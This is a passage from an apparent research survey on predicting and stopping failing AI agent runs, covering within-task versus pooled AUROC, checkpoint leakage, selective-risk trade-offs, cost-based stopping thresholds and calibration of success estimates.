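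An oracle needs earlier attempts at the task, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor that saw only the bug report and project name reached a pooled AUROC of just 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Better descriptions of the task help a lot. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's designers had labelled each task with a domain and one of three difficulty levels, and these two labels alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that read the run scored lower on this measure, between 0.732 and 0.752.

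Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested how much information from the run improves predictions once earlier outcomes are known. On LiveClawBench, adding the entire run to the oracle's failure rate raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 but did not reduce the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

### What the first few turns reveal

The group's own predictors use simple features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and word frequencies. On the SWE-agent runs, their within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 at turn 2 to 0.599 at turn 10 and 0.653 at turn 20. Some of this rise could reflect a change in which runs were left, since more than half had ended by turn 20. But AUROC rose similarly in a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC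 did not rise and was still about chance at turn 20, although pooled AUROC was about 0.66 throughout.

Weak features might explain these results, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested estimators that others had designed. One came from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make benchmarking new agents cheaper. This estimator learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, and its inputs include the task text and, where available, the size of the reference fix and the number of tests. Recognising hard tasks is legitimate here, because the aim is to reproduce a benchmark score. On SWE-rebench, the estimator's released features gave a pooled AUROC as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. The within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps, and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run. It was slightly higher on the SWE-agent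 runs, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reported one of the highest pooled scores, up to 0.94. Its method merges recorded runs into a finite-state machine, a map of the activities that agents move between, and predicts failure from how a run behaves in each state. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description. Their version closely matched the published result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799), so it is probably faithful to the original. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

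Hidden states did no better. The group trained linear probes on four layers of the two models in the Latent Programming Horizons runs, after one, three, five and ten turns. Only one probe setting was clearly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551. The probes themselves worked, since they identified the project name almost perfectly and scored 1.000 on a planted feature that revealed the outcome. For Laguna-XS.2 runs that fit in 16,000 tokens, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.554, but a value such as 0.53 remains possible.

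Bulut had found the same drop a month earlier. A probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 over 128 mathematics problems. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures in 256 attempts each, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. A second probe, trained after removing each problem's average hidden state, reached 0.556 by token 32. Most of the remaining signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

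These results suggest that the high early scores of Ruan and colleagues' hidden-state probes may partly reflect task difficulty, because those scores are pooled across tasks. The steep rise over the first three rounds of WebShop doesn't rule this out, since a page of search results with no suitable product can be a sign of a hard request as well as a bad search. But nobody has repeated the within-task test in the two environments they used, where runs are much shorter than in coding and a single early mistake may matter more.

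Stronger agents seem to fail less predictably. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model but no better than chance for the two strongest (0.444 and 0.490). The figures for individual models are rough, because this collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model. In the SWE-agent runs, the AUROC at turn 10 was also lower for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters (0.569) than for the one with 8 billion (0.636). If this pattern holds, a monitor tested on one agent will do worse on a newer, stronger one.

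### Checkpoints that leak the future

Another problem with some published scores is that they come from testing the estimator "25% of the way through" each run, which is a common method. That point is step 10 of a 40-step run and step 25 of a 100-step run, so a live system can't check there because it doesn't know how long the run will be. In the test, the length of the prefix also gives away the length of the run, since a 25-step prefix always comes from a 100-step run. Long runs usually fail, so the estimator can predict failure from the prefix's length alone.

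Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on their copy of the automaton. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614. About half of the automaton's apparent skill at the 25% checkpoint, measured from the chance level of 0.5, therefore disappeared when it had no information about when the run would end.

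FailFast, the text-reading monitor by Wang and colleagues, also uses a fraction, but of the 100-step limit that applies to every run. This limit is known in advance, so the fraction leaks no information from later in the run.

### Training an agent to report its own chances

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to build the missing signal into the agent itself. At each step the agent writes its next action and then a number from 0 to 100, its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Training rewards the number according to how the attempt ends:

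reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the confidence as a fraction and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that says 0.8 earns 0.96 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Honesty pays best on average. If the true chance is 0.3, saying 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and saying 0.8 earns 0.54.

The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempts each training task six times. Training compares each attempt's outcome and confidence reward with the group averages and reinforces whatever did better. In a version trained on recorded runs instead, the pooled AUROC of the confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three text environments. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the same steps. Failed attempts continue until the step limit, so nearly all late steps belong to failures, and any score that falls over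 time will look predictive.

Hathidara tried to remove the effects of task difficulty and step number by making several comparisons with four versions of the confidence reward on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text world. The last row compares attempts at the same task only when they are at the same step number.

| Comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
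| All tasks together, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| All tasks together, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, using each task's average confidence, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task and at the same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

Training made the agent better at knowing, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but did not measurably improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen the within-task score over the first three steps as the main test in advance, and none of the four versions passed it. The test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training. Before training, the agent had a slight ability to tell good attempts from bad ones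 at the same task, and training left it roughly unchanged.

The training method may favour recognising hard tasks over recognising failing runs. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes the agent's confidence down at every step, including the first, so the agent learns that this kind of task goes badly. It can learn what a bad attempt looks like only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

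In a second environment, TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps did rise, by 0.07 on the tasks that could be compared. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the trained agent still scored only 0.506, where 0.5 is chance, and an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format scored 0.517.

### When runs of the same task can be told apart

The results of *Divergent Paths* seem to contradict this directly. It includes only tasks with both successful and failed runs and computes the AUROC separately for each task and model, so recognising a hard task can't raise the score. Each of three models attempted every task 50 times, on benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. Simple classifiers, trained on about 33 labelled runs of one task and tested on its remaining runs, reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. The best classifier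 for each combination of benchmark and model scored at least 0.77.

The paper's main system, Precog-RM, needs fewer labels. It turns every action and result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network combines these into one point per run. The system averages the points of the known successes and of the known failures, then compares a new run with both averages:

Pr(success) = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f)),

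where d_s and d_f are the distances to the average success and the average failure. A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets 0.73. With just one labelled success and one labelled failure of the task, the average AUROC was 0.87 on the customer-service benchmark, and with eight of each it was 0.93.

These scores are for complete runs, which is the most obvious difference from the early predictors. Timing can't fully explain the gap, though, because the behavioural predictors of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.656 on Latent Programming Horizons and 0.587 on LiveClawBench, also on complete runs.

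The labelled runs probably matter more. A dozen successful runs of a refund request show a classifier which database calls lead to success, which nearly gives it the correct answer. *Divergent Paths* reports that an untrained network with random weights still scored 0.83 on customer service when given four labelled successes and four labelled failures for comparison. Training on that benchmark raised the score to 0.92, while training only on other benchmarks lowered it to between 0.76 and 0.82. The system has learned to compare runs within a familiar domain but not to recognise failure in general.

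How well estimators predict success also depends on the kind of task. A customer-service agent succeeds by making the right changes to a database, and the record shows every change. A coding agent succeeds if its edit passes tests that aren't in the record. In the medical benchmark, success depends on a final diagnosis, and Precog-RM's scores were lower (0.78 to 0.87). To find out why, *Divergent Paths* asked the models for a diagnosis ten times from the same interview history. In 17% to 34% of cases, the same history led to a real mix of right and wrong answers. No estimator could have predicted those outcomes from the history, and even a perfect one would have had an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. For GPT-5.6-Terra, a stronger model, the limit was 0.99. So a stronger agent isn't always harder to predict, at least when the evidence is complete.

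Some evidence suggests that there is a usable signal before a run ends. The version of Precog-RM that stops runs early was usually right on customer service and function calling, but near chance on the medical tasks. It also had labelled runs of each task to compare with. Reinforcement learning, the setting it was built for, routinely produces such runs because the same task is attempted many times, but a company fixing a bug for the first time has no labelled runs of that task.

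It is harder to tell whether FailFast recognises failing runs or hard tasks, because it works on new coding tasks. Its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. By then the SWE-agent runs also had a within-task signal, though the SWE-rebench runs did not. The same-task pairs alone are probably not enough. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor directly to rank runs of the same task, it reached only 0.547 at turn 5. FailFast also learns from test results at intermediate steps and reads the text with a language model, either of which could help. Wang and colleagues report how many failures it catches across all their test tasks together, but not a within-task AUROC, which they could compute from their five runs of each of 100 test tasks. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of FailFast's success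 comes from recognising hard bugs.

Some runs do fail early, and the early drops that Shen and colleagues measured were real. But a mistake can cause a run to fail while leaving little trace in the text, because a search that led to the wrong file looks much like one that led to the right file. The findings may therefore conflict because an estimator can recognise the wrong file when it has past runs of the same task, but mostly can't without them.

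### Stopping bad runs or choosing better tasks

If an estimator mainly predicts which tasks are hard, stopping runs may be a poor use of it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, and the tokens that run used are subtracted from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task counts as solved. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the tokens run out.

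The simplest policy, round-robin, goes through the tasks in order. An allocation policy instead favours tasks the agent is likely to solve at low cost. One version ranks the tasks once, by another model's success rate divided by the average cost of a run. Another version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task, starting from that model's results. The range centres on about 0.83 for a task the model solved nine times out of ten, and about 0.17 for a task it solved once in ten. The policy draws a random value from each range, divides it by the task's average cost, attempts the task with the highest result, and updates that task's range if the attempt fails.

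With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 2 million tokens, round-robin solved 53 tasks, Thompson sampling 162 and the fixed ranking 167. A policy given the true success rates solved 173. The borrowed information was this good because the same tasks were hard for both models (their success rates had a correlation of 0.86). On SWE-rebench, where the information came from weaker models using different software, starting with no information solved more tasks (52.5 against 46.1).

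Aborting runs worked poorly in a test on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2. The group used the automaton to stop runs at turn 5, with a threshold tuned on other tasks. This policy solved no more tasks than round-robin and 17 to 49 fewer than allocation, depending on the budget. Adding the automaton to Thompson sampling reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which is within the noise.

The group then replaced the automaton with artificial monitors whose within-task AUROC they could set. Adding a monitor to allocation began to help when its AUROC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million. Real monitors at that stage of a run score 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC is probably lower with the larger budget because allocation runs out of easy tasks and moves on to ones where most runs fail.

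These thresholds depend on the test conditions. When the monitor's mistakes fell mainly on the harder tasks, the threshold rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and began to help only at 25 million. The artificial monitors also act at turn 5, so the figures don't apply to a monitor like FailFast that waits until step 20, when there is more evidence but less left to save.

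The replay favours allocation in some ways. It gives the policy each task's average token use in advance, calculated from the same runs being replayed. It also assumes that the system finds out after each run whether the task is solved, which happens in a benchmark but often doesn't in real work. Above all, it counts every solved task equally. That suits someone with hundreds of bugs and a limited budget, who can leave the hard ones for later, but not someone with only one bug to fix, who has no other task to use the tokens on.

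### Declining a task before it starts

If the prediction at turn 5 rests on the difficulty of the task, the estimator could have made it at step 0. The system could then have avoided those five turns by declining the task or sending it to a stronger model or a person. Restarting the same agent after an alarm that reflects task difficulty is also less promising, because the new run faces the same hard task.

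How well this works depends on what is known about the task. Earlier attempts by the same agent or a similar one are the best guide, followed by good descriptions of the task. On LiveClawBench, agents failed 31% of the tasks in the easiest of the designers' three levels, 71% in the middle one and 96% in the hardest, so declining the hardest level would have avoided many failures and lost few successes. For coding, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks using static properties of the task, and 0.786 using the problem statement alone. Both scores are well above the AUROC of about 0.60 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own text predictor reached on other collections.

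Such scores need the same scrutiny as those of run monitors. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examined predictors that combine an ability score for each agent with a difficulty score for each task. When every task was assigned the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. A team that wants to use a predictor to decline tasks for one agent on one kind of work should therefore test it on that agent and that work.

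The agent's confidence can also be measured during the first few steps of a task. On ALFWorld, Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts. On the half of the tasks where its average confidence over the first three steps was highest, it succeeded in 36%. Training the confidence estimates improved how well they ranked individual steps but did not raise the 36%. Three steps take little compute, but stopping the other half of the tasks would abandon some that the agent could have solved.

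## What is traded away when the threshold is raised?

Keeping only the half of the tasks where Hathidara's untrained agent was most confident would raise its success rate from 20% to 36%, but reduce its successes from 20 to 18 per 100 original tasks. Every trigger involves some trade-off like this, which is usually measured with metrics from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer.

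### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a classifier as a pair of functions. The function f gives an answer for an input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system accepts that answer and 0 if it rejects it. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over inputs and ℓ(x) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For agents, coverage is the share of runs that the trigger allows to finish, and selective risk is the failure rate among those runs.

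Very low risk can require very low coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that even linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, must in some cases reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) puts a threshold on a neural network's confidence score. Each threshold gives a coverage (the share of inputs the network answers) and a risk (the error rate on those answers), and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that got 29% of pictures wrong when it answered on all of them, and about 6% wrong when it answered only on the half where it was most confident. A perfect confidence score would rank every error below every correct answer, so the risk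 here would be zero at any coverage up to 71%.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. An agent that often fails has a large area even with a perfect estimator. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest possible area, which is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the failure rate at full coverage. If a third of runs fail, this minimum is about 0.06, while random guessing gives an area of about 0.33.

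Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. With 500 runs, a failure with the highest score adds about ten times as much to the area as one in the middle of the ranking. Their alternative metric divides the undetected failures by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to about two. Switching to it changed the ranking of confidence-scoring methods on five of six datasets.

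### What changes when the input is a run

A run counts towards coverage only if it passes every check, so the curve depends on both the estimator and its schedule of checks. *LEMON* (2026) similarly stops text generation at the first token where confidence falls below the threshold, but measures coverage in tokens. Counting whole runs makes more sense for most agent tasks, because partial work, such as half a bug fix, usually has no value.

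Rejecting a picture takes almost no computation, whereas a stopped agent has already used tokens, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't show how many. At the 5% false-alarm setting, Wang and colleagues' FailFast monitor and their version of AgentStop each stopped 20.4% of the 9-billion-parameter agent's runs and caught about the same share of its failures, so they were at nearly the same point in the risk-coverage plane. But FailFast saved 15.7% of all tokens and AgentStop only 10.2%, because AgentStop raised its alarms later.

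Stopping an agent can also leave the user worse off than if the run had never started, because the agent may already have renamed half the files in a project or cancelled a booking without yet making its replacement. A classifier, by contrast, leaves a picture unchanged when it rejects it.

### The trade in 500 coding runs

FailFast's published results for Qwen3.6-27B illustrate the trade-off. Of the 500 test runs, 333 succeeded and 167 failed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Wang and colleagues report. Each setting is a target false-alarm rate, and a higher rate means a higher threshold on the predicted chance of success.

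| Setting | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Coverage | Selective risk | Successes delivered, share of all runs | Failures delivered, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.4% | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| 5% | 51 | 16 | 86.6% | 26.8% | 63.4% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 76 | 33 | 78.2% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 18.2% |
| 15% | 97 | 49 | 70.8% | 19.8% | 56.8% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 105 | 65 | 66.0% | 18.8% | 53.6% | 12.4% |
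| 25% | 114 | 80 | 61.2% | 17.3% | 50.6% | 10.6% |

At the 25% setting, the agent delivers 253 successes instead of 333. Someone who saw only the finished work would think it had improved, because the failure rate among finished runs is about half of what it was without a trigger. The share of all runs that deliver a success equals coverage × (1 − selective risk), here 0.612 × 0.827 = 0.506, and a trigger that only aborts runs cannot raise it. In return, the user gets fewer bad results, 53 instead of 167, and a smaller bill.

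As the threshold rises, each increase stops more successes for every failure it catches. Raising it from 5% to 10% stops another 25 failures and 17 successes. Raising it from 15% to 20% stops another 8 failures and 16 successes, or two successes per failure. A perfect estimator would stop exactly the 167 failures and have no selective risk at 66.6% coverage. FailFast's selective risk is 18.8% at almost the same coverage.

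Letting a system do very little is also an easy way to make it look reliable. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 100 questions, the first gives about 5 correct answers and the second gives 72. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where it was most confident, so a fair comparison of error rates requires both models to answer the same share of questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports "lost value", meaning abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly.

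### The threshold that costs imply

The curve shows which trades are available, and the costs determine which one to choose. Suppose a success is worth V, a bad result does harm L, and finishing the run will cost another c. Money already spent is gone either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. If stopping is worth nothing and the run has a chance p of succeeding, continuing to the end is worth on average

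pV − (1 − p)L − c.

This is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L).

Suppose a coding agent's failed fixes do no harm because a reviewer always catches them. If a working fix is worth $20 and finishing the run costs $1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so even an unpromising run should usually continue. Now suppose an agent buys non-refundable tickets, and finishing the run again costs $1. If the right ticket saves the user $20 of effort and the wrong one costs $180, the threshold is 181/200, or 90.5%. A run with a 60% chance of success should continue in the first case and stop in the second.

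*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that choose between listed options, gives the same formula for a yes-or-no decision, but without the running cost. The answer should be yes when the probability that yes is correct is at least the penalty for a wrong yes divided by the sum of the penalties for a wrong yes and a wrong no.

The rule can also show what running costs and harm from failures would justify a given setting. Of the 67 runs that FailFast stops at the 5% setting, 16 (24%) would have succeeded. If failures are harmless, stopping these runs is worthwhile only if finishing them would have cost, on average, more than 24% of the value of a success. Raising the setting from 15% to 20% stops 24 more runs, two-thirds of which would have succeeded. Ignoring running costs, stopping those runs makes sense only if a failure does at least twice as much harm as a success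 does good.

Often nobody can put a number on these losses. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the loss from either an error or a handover is hard to quantify. The usual alternative is to fix a target. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between setting a maximum risk and maximizing coverage, and setting a minimum coverage and minimizing risk. Wang and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate instead. A target chosen on old runs may not hold on new ones. Even if it holds on average, the risk among hard tasks may be well above the limit, as Salem, Pontes and colleagues found for question answering (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026).

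The formula needs one more term if stopping itself does damage. Suppose the ticket agent has cancelled the user's old booking and not yet bought the new one, and leaving the user without a ticket does $100 of harm. With D for this damage, the threshold becomes

(L + c − D) / (V + L) = (180 + 1 − 100) / 200 = 40.5%.

Halfway through the exchange, the agent should therefore continue even at a chance of success that would have been far too low to justify starting. But the threshold is higher if stopping is worth something, for example because a person can take over the task.

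### The option to stop later

The formula compares stopping now with running to the end, but a trigger that checks repeatedly can also let the agent run a few more steps before the choice is made. Suppose a success is worth $20, a failure does no harm, finishing costs $3, and the chance of success is 10%. That chance is below the threshold of 3/20, or 15%, so under the formula the agent should stop.

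But say the first 50 cents of that $3 pay for a test that shows whether the agent is editing the right file. There is a 20% chance that it is, which would raise the chance of success to 50%. Otherwise the chance of success falls to zero and the trigger stops the run. If the file is right, continuing is worth 0.5 × $20 − $2.50 = $7.50. Paying for the test is therefore worth 0.2 × $7.50 − $0.50 = $1.00 on average, while committing to the whole run would lose $1.00 on average. So the run should continue, even though its chance of success is below the threshold.

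Problems of this kind are known as optimal stopping problems. The general solution is to work backwards from the last possible step using

W(h) = max { S(h), −c(h) + E[W(h′)] }.

Here W(h) is the value of a run with history h if the trigger makes the best decisions from then on, S(h) is the value of stopping now, c(h) is the cost of the next step, and h′ is the history after that step. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) applies an equation of this form to models that revise their own output, with the same cost for every revision. A constant cost suits agents less well, because the model has to read a longer history at each step. *STARE* (2026), which studies agents that search long videos, lets the cost depend on the state of the run. It points out that continuing can be worth more in one state than in another, even when both have similar support for an answer.

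So the chance of success alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. Two coding runs may both have a 10% chance, but if one is about to run an informative test and the other is rereading the same files, there is good reason to continue only the first.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, found evidence of this in a simpler problem. Their system decides how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it starts work. The payoff is 1 if the agent gets every tool it needs and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each tool. They show that even a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether the current tools are enough can lead to stopping at the wrong point, because the decision also depends on how much the next tool would help and the penalty for adding it. Their system learns the difference in payoff between stopping now and the best continuation, and its training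 gives more weight to mistakes that would lose more payoff. It achieved a higher payoff than a threshold on predicted sufficiency in all ten comparisons on retail customer-service tasks, and the difference was statistically clear in nine. An agent trigger could be trained in the same way, but it would have to estimate what happens after each possible stopping point, whereas Feng and colleagues could calculate this from the list of required tools.

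### Dynamic abstention

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal stopping to language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, which represents the worth of a fallback such as asking a stronger model. After every token, the system estimates the value function, which is the expected reward from letting the model finish. In the paper's main setting, this is the probability of a correct answer, and the system abstains when the estimate falls below r.

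Ideally, the system would compare r with the value of continuing while keeping the option to abstain later. But that value and the stopping rule depend on each other, so Davidov and colleagues instead use the value function of the original model, which never abstains. This makes their rule practical, but it leaves out the benefit of being able to abstain later.

If the value function is exact, the rule's average reward is provably at least as high as that of never abstaining, and strictly higher if the model can reach any point where the value is below r. The rule also does at least as well as applying the same threshold to the prompt alone. But it can do worse than a single check at a later token, because it may already have stopped an answer that would have recovered by then.

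Suppose abstaining earns a reward r of 0.3, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.25 at token 50. The rule abstains. By token 100, the chance would have become either 0.5 or 0, with equal probability. A system that checked only at token 100 would earn 0.5 on average in the first case and abstain for 0.3 in the second, for an overall average of 0.4. Davidov and colleagues call this difference of 0.1 the "option value of waiting". It disappears if answers with a low value never recover before the later check.

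They also prove that the rule is the best possible when the original model is optimal. This is a demanding condition, since such a model would always produce the best available answer. Its prospects would then never change while it wrote, so waiting would gain nothing.

The reward also leaves out the cost of tokens, so abstaining at token 20 gets the same reward as abstaining at token 2,000. Savings are a side effect that the group measures separately. A trigger meant to save money would need the cost term c(h) from the equation above.

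Davidov and colleagues tested a small network that reads a model's hidden state after every token and estimates the chance of a correct answer. They ran it with two models on school mathematics and olympiad problems, and compared it with methods that decide whether to abstain based on the prompt or at one fixed token. At every rate of abstention, using the network gave the highest accuracy on the problems that were answered. The gap was largest for Phi-3, a small model that solves only 16% of the olympiad problems. When the system abstained on 90% of them, Phi-3 was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best alternative. It therefore gave about 6 correct answers per 100 problems instead of 16, which is a more extreme version of the trade in the FailFast table.

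The extra accuracy cost some of the savings. When abstaining on 10% of problems, the system saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a method that decides before the model starts writing. (Davidov and colleagues write that a lower r gives higher accuracy among answered problems, but in their results accuracy rises as the system abstains more, which requires a higher threshold.)

These experiments involve reasoning and not tool use. A wrong line of reasoning changes nothing outside the text, so the fallback can be worth the same at every token. An agent that uses tools can take actions such as cancelling a booking, which change the value of stopping from one step to the next. Davidov and colleagues suggest future work in which r depends on the state, but they haven't tested this.

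They also found that the scale of the scores doesn't matter if the threshold is chosen to give a certain rate of abstention, because only the ranking counts. But if the threshold comes from real costs, as in the formula (L + c) / (V + L), a score of 0.3 has to mean a 30% chance of success.

### Thresholds from outside and refusals from within

All the triggers so far act on the agent from outside. Developers can instead train a model to decline when it expects to fail, for example by rewarding correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. The trained model then has one fixed combination of risk and coverage, whereas developers can adjust an outside threshold to trade one against the other. A company could use the same estimator with a threshold of 5% for bug fixes and 90% for purchases, but it might need to train two separate models to get the same result without a threshold.

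Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on factual questions at equal coverage. Of the answers withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong with the training method that uses these rewards, and 84.6% with an outside threshold on how well several sampled answers agreed in meaning. The trained model still made fewer errors, because training had also made it better at answering. Retraining it with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. When the group trained a model only for accuracy and applied an outside threshold, its average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train abstention.

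Writing the threshold into the prompt did not work in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), though it would take fewer resources than either approach. Two open models produced nearly the same results when given confidence thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 for the statements in a long text.

Tool-using agents may recognise that a task is going badly and still continue. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that, in some conditions, returned only irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet five of the seven agents rarely stopped to answer after five useless results in a row, doing so on at most 7% of the questions. They usually searched until their eight actions ran out. Telling the agents to answer after five useless results helped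 only partly.

The group then had the software around the model enforce that rule by removing every action except answering. With the failing tool, every agent answered more questions correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered only one of 284 questions after five useless results, but when forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Stopping here means answering from what the agent already knows rather than abandoning the task, and the rule counts the agent's own judgments instead of predicting success. Still, the result is direct evidence that an agent can recognise trouble and not stop.

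However, an agent's own refusal can be more precise than an outside abort. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks where the agent discovers a danger while working, such as a legal hold on files it was told to delete. An agent passes if it completes the safe parts and refuses the dangerous one, whereas an outside abort would stop both. A success estimator might not trigger an abort at all, because deleting the files is what the user asked for. The two methods can also be combined. Allahyar and colleagues describe a system that accepts the model's own "I don't know" and applies a confidence threshold to the remaining answers.

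## How is the threshold calibrated, and what can be guaranteed?

A team that sets the threshold from costs needs scores that are true probabilities of success. The scores don't have to be probabilities if the team only wants to avoid stopping many runs that would have succeeded, because it can choose a threshold that the scores of successful runs rarely fall below. Researchers call both tasks calibration, but the two use different data and give different guarantees.

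### Making a score of 0.3 mean 30%

An estimator's probabilities are calibrated if 30% of the runs it scores at 0.3 succeed, 80% of those it scores at 0.8, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and success rate. Suppose an estimator scores 60 runs at 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) succeed. It scores another 40 runs at 0.3, and 10 of them (25%) succeed. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of runs, is an ECE of 0.11. Real scores are rarely identical, so researchers first group similar ones into bins.

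Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, a paper on robots, point out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated without looking at its input. An estimator that gave all 100 runs in the example a score of 0.55, their overall success rate, would have an ECE of zero. It would also be useless as a trigger, because it couldn't tell any two runs apart. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), accounts for both problems:

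Brier = E[(F − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

Here F is the score and η is the true success rate among runs with that score. The term with F measures miscalibration, and the other term measures how mixed the outcomes are among runs with the same score. The estimator with an ECE of 0.11 gets 0.0145 + 0.1875 = 0.202, and the constant one gets 0 + 0.2475 = 0.2475. Lower is better, so the informative estimator does better than the constant one despite being miscalibrated.

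Miscalibrated scores are often easy to repair. Platt scaling replaces a score p with

p′ = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the logistic function and a and b are two numbers fitted to the outcomes of finished runs. Temperature scaling usually fits only a. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.52 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62. The order of the runs stays the same as long as a is positive, and so does the AUROC.

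Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, show how much can be wrong with scores that have an unchanged AUROC. They asked the model Gemma 4 31B for its confidence at every step of 201 customer-service runs, and most of its answers were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They judge such a series of predictions with a trajectory proper score,

TPS = Σ w_t · S(F_t, Y),

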